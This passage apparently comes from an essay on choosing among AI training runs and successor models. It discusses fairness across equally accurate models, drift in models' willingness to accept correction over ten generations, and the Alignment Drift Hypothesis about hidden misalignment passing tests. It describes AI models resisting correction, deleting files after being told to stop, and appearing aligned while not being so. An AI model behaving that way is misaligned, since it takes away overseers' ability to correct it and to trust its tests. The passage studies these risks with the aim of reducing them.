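The monitor ignored performance differences within the noise so that the choice would depend on harm, whereas a developer following the variability rule ignores the difference in harm when it is within the noise. In the invented example, the rule accepts a successor at 87% because one run was at 86%. By the reasoning of Black and colleagues, the run at 95% matters more, because it shows that equally well-trained models can do better.

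A defender can fairly object that the successor may be much more capable than any of the reference runs, so the run at 95% is not a substitute for it. The successor should instead be compared with other runs of the new process. If the developer trained ten and an equally capable one accepts correction more often, the developer needs a reason for releasing the one at 87%. If it trained only one, it should be judged by whether a reasonable developer would have trained more, which may not be the case for a very expensive model.

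The legal basis for the argument has weakened in credit. The US consumer finance regulator's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), states that the main law on credit discrimination does not authorise claims of disparate impact. The Supreme Court has recognised such claims in employment and housing but has never decided whether they are allowed in credit. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued over the rule in October. The moral argument still applies whatever the courts decide. A company that could easily have avoided a harm cannot excuse it by pointing out that its model is as accurate as the alternatives.

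### How much better the best run can be

In principle, deliberately choosing a model can greatly improve fairness. For two of the three datasets in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, some models gave two groups equal rates of favourable predictions while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. A random model from the Rashomon set, the set of models with nearly the best accuracy, was much less fair. But ordinary training would reach few of the models in that set. Drawing many models at random and keeping the fairest is closer to choosing among training runs, and it gave mixed results.

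Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, are more doubtful about what equally good models can offer. They simulated a hospital care programme with places for only some of the qualified patients, and used four methods to produce many models with nearly equal loss. With every method, even the fairest selection required Black patients to be sicker than white patients to get a place. When there were places for a quarter of the patients, the Black patients in these fairest selections had about 1.1 to 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as the white patients. An ideal selection with just as many qualified patients would have lowered the ratio to about 0.9. Between 15% and 30% of qualified patients did not get a place under any of the models.

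The ideal selection is a demanding standard because it requires knowing which patients will be ill in the coming year. Even so, the experiment shows that a large set of models can offer little choice. In one setting, reshuffling the training data produced 959 models but only about 75 different lists of patients, while training on different samples of the data produced 997 models and 997 different lists. A developer that changes only the seed may therefore be searching in the least productive way, and could do better by varying the data or the recipe.

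Jain and colleagues attribute part of the problem to biases in the data that made all the good models treat some qualified people as poor candidates. Choosing among runs cannot remove a bias that all of them share. In the invented example, if the developer wants its models to accept correction 99% of the time, the target is 2.5 standard deviations above the average run. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one run in 160 would reach it, so fixing the training recipe would probably be cheaper than repeating runs until one did.

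The run with the best score also tends to have a true rate below that score. If the real differences between runs have a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, as estimated earlier, a run that scored 95% on 100 interruptions probably has a true rate of around 92%. The developer should retest the chosen run on new questions before relying on its score. Black and colleagues likewise say that companies must check whether a smaller disparity holds up on data not used in the search. They also warn against using the search to justify a system that nobody should use, since the least harmful of ten bad models may still be too harmful.

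### When neither model is clearly better

The argument from discrimination law works only if there is a harm that people can measure and agree to reduce. Some values meet this condition. For example, if two equally capable models differ in how often they keep deleting files after a person has told them to stop, everyone can agree that the one that does it less often is better.

When two models are compared on many traits, one will seldom be better on all of them. A run that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse more harmless ones. If two runs differ at random on 20 independent traits, the chance that the first is better on all 20 is about one in a million. The duty to choose the less harmful model requires the developer to reject a run that is worse than another in some respects and better in none, but most pairs of runs will involve a trade-off. The developer then has to decide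 which traits matter more, using a standard that does not come from the runs.

For some differences between runs, neither side is better, or people disagree about which one is. Suppose one run leans slightly towards one political party and another leans equally far towards its rival. If the developer wants balance, it can look for a run closer to the middle. If it has no such run, it could pick one of the two at random, which would at least prevent whoever builds the model from choosing the lean.

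Jain and colleagues mention a similar proposal by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who suggest that decision-makers choose at random among equally good models so that different companies do not all reject the same people. The argument from arbitrariness also works best when the models are equally good. But choosing at random is a poor way to decide between runs that score 95% and 87% on a trait where higher is better, so the developer needs to decide whether a trait is of this kind before it sees which run was selected.

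### Ten generations

A developer that replaces its model ten times also needs to know how far the tenth successor's values can be from the original's. That depends on what each model passes on to the next.

If every model is an independent run of one fixed recipe, changes don't accumulate over generations, because each run's score deviates from the recipe's average independently of earlier runs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the difference between any two runs has a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, whether they are one generation apart or ten.

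Drift accumulates when each model shapes the training of the next, for instance by writing its training data, and the developer measures the tolerance from the latest model each time. In the simplest case, each model starts from its predecessor's values and moves by a step of size s. If the steps are random and independent, their variances add, so after n generations the typical distance from the first model's values is √n × s. If every step goes in the same direction, the distance is n × s.

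Suppose the original model accepts correction in 92% of cases and this rate changes by two percentage points each generation. The developer accepts any successor within 4.5 points of the latest model, a margin equal to half the width of the original range. The table does not cap rates at 100%.

| Generation | Typical distance from 92 if steps are random | Score if every step is a fall | Test against the latest model | Test against the original range of 86 to 95 |
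|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 90% | passes | passes |
| 3 | 3.5 points | 86% | passes | passes |
| 4 | 4.0 points | 84% | passes | fails |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 72% | passes | fails |

The last two columns show the line of models whose score keeps falling. The tenth successor resists correction in 28 cases out of 100, compared with 8 for the original, although every model in between passed comfortably. Many value tests would not have detected a fall of two points.

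A range fixed at the start catches the decline in the fourth generation, but it can also reject improvement. If each successor accepted correction two points more often than the last, the second would score 96% and fail, even if the developer wanted 99%. The fixed range would also reject many models whose scores had only drifted at random. If each step is equally likely to be up or down, about three in four lines of successors leave the range at least once within ten generations.

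If people agree on which direction is better for a trait, the developer can set only a lower limit and raise it after a real improvement, so that successors can get better but not drift back down. If a trait can go wrong in either direction, the developer needs both an upper and a lower limit, and a good reason each time it moves one.

A new model usually inherits only part of its predecessor's deviation from the training recipe's average, because the recipe also pulls each model towards that average. If each model inherits a share a of the deviation and steady pressure adds c points per generation, the total shift never exceeds c/(1 − a). With two points of pressure per generation, the shift approaches 4 points if models inherit half the deviation. If they inherit 90%, it reaches 13 points after ten generations and approaches 20.

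In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, students learned from ordinary questions and no opinions, and the gap between students was only 2 to 9% of the gap between their teachers. At that rate, very little would accumulate over generations, though a predecessor that wrote the examples meant to teach values could presumably pass on much more.

### Where a steady push could come from

Choosing among runs can turn random variation into steps in one direction, even if no one intends it. With the earlier correlation of −0.5 between programming skill and acceptance of correction, picking the run that programs best out of ten lowers acceptance by about 2.6 points on average. If each successor inherits the whole change and the developer picks the same way every time, the average drop reaches about 26 points after ten generations.

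A researcher has studied a faster version of this process in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, after fine-tuning them to favour either risky gambles or insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The researcher measured how much the six answers varied on the value in question and how strongly the judge's preferences correlated with that value. The product of the two measurements predicted well how far the kept answers would be from the average of all six. After training, the model moved to roughly where the kept answers were.

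Measurements from the first round alone predicted where a run would end up, with an average error of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for a forecast of no change. Most of the movement came in the first few rounds, and then the runs levelled off, so multiplying the first step by the number of rounds would have greatly overstated the total change. In one set of runs that differed only in their seeds, the judge's correlation with the value shifted during the runs, and the value rose in some and fell in others. The loops were short and the models small, but they show that a selection process can move a value a long way and that people can often predict where it will end up.

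The variability rule usually allows faster drift when training runs vary more. When a developer chooses among runs, the resulting shift in values is a fixed number of standard deviations, and the tolerance usually is too. If the spread between runs doubles, both double, so successors pass as easily as before while the line of models drifts twice as fast.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore a more general worry. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis holds that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable measures. They compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot in a cold room, a special arrangement that random changes tend to destroy. Developers can correct the misalignment they detect, but whatever their tests miss survives, so undetected misalignment becomes more common over time.

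Clymer and colleagues also give a strong reason to doubt this. To survive the tests, a model must be misaligned and look aligned, and that combination, like alignment itself, is unlikely to arise by chance. Drift would favour it only if there were many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and they know of no experiment that has tested this. They note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which nobody trained to be harmless or honest, produced mostly benign reasoning. In their small experiment, one model hardly drifted under repeated fine-tuning, while another became more misaligned and then less so. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably either wrong or harmless in practice.

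A critical commenter on their post argues that breaking a model's fine-tuning would most likely make it behave like the underlying text predictor again, which might be incoherent but would not amount to pursuing a bad goal. The commenter adds that if developers reward a model only for completing tasks and it loses its other values, they have trained it towards the wrong goal, and "drift" is the wrong word. The label matters less to someone applying the variability rule, because a steady push from the reward accumulates whatever it is called.

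How fast undetected drift builds up depends heavily on the initial mix of agents. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents with different tendencies to drift and removed any that a detector caught being misaligned. Most of the fast drifters disappeared early, so alignment declined only logarithmically with the number of steps, much more slowly than in either column of the table. But when few of the original agents were slow to drift, more misalignment built up before the decline levelled off.

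Their argument also shows a weakness in the fixed reference. The original range limits drift only on the traits that the original tests measure, so after ten generations of passing those tests, a line of models may have changed in ways that nobody thought to measure at the start. The developer can partly address this by storing the original reference models as well as their scores. Whenever someone devises a better test, the developer can then run it on the first and latest generations to see how far the values have moved.
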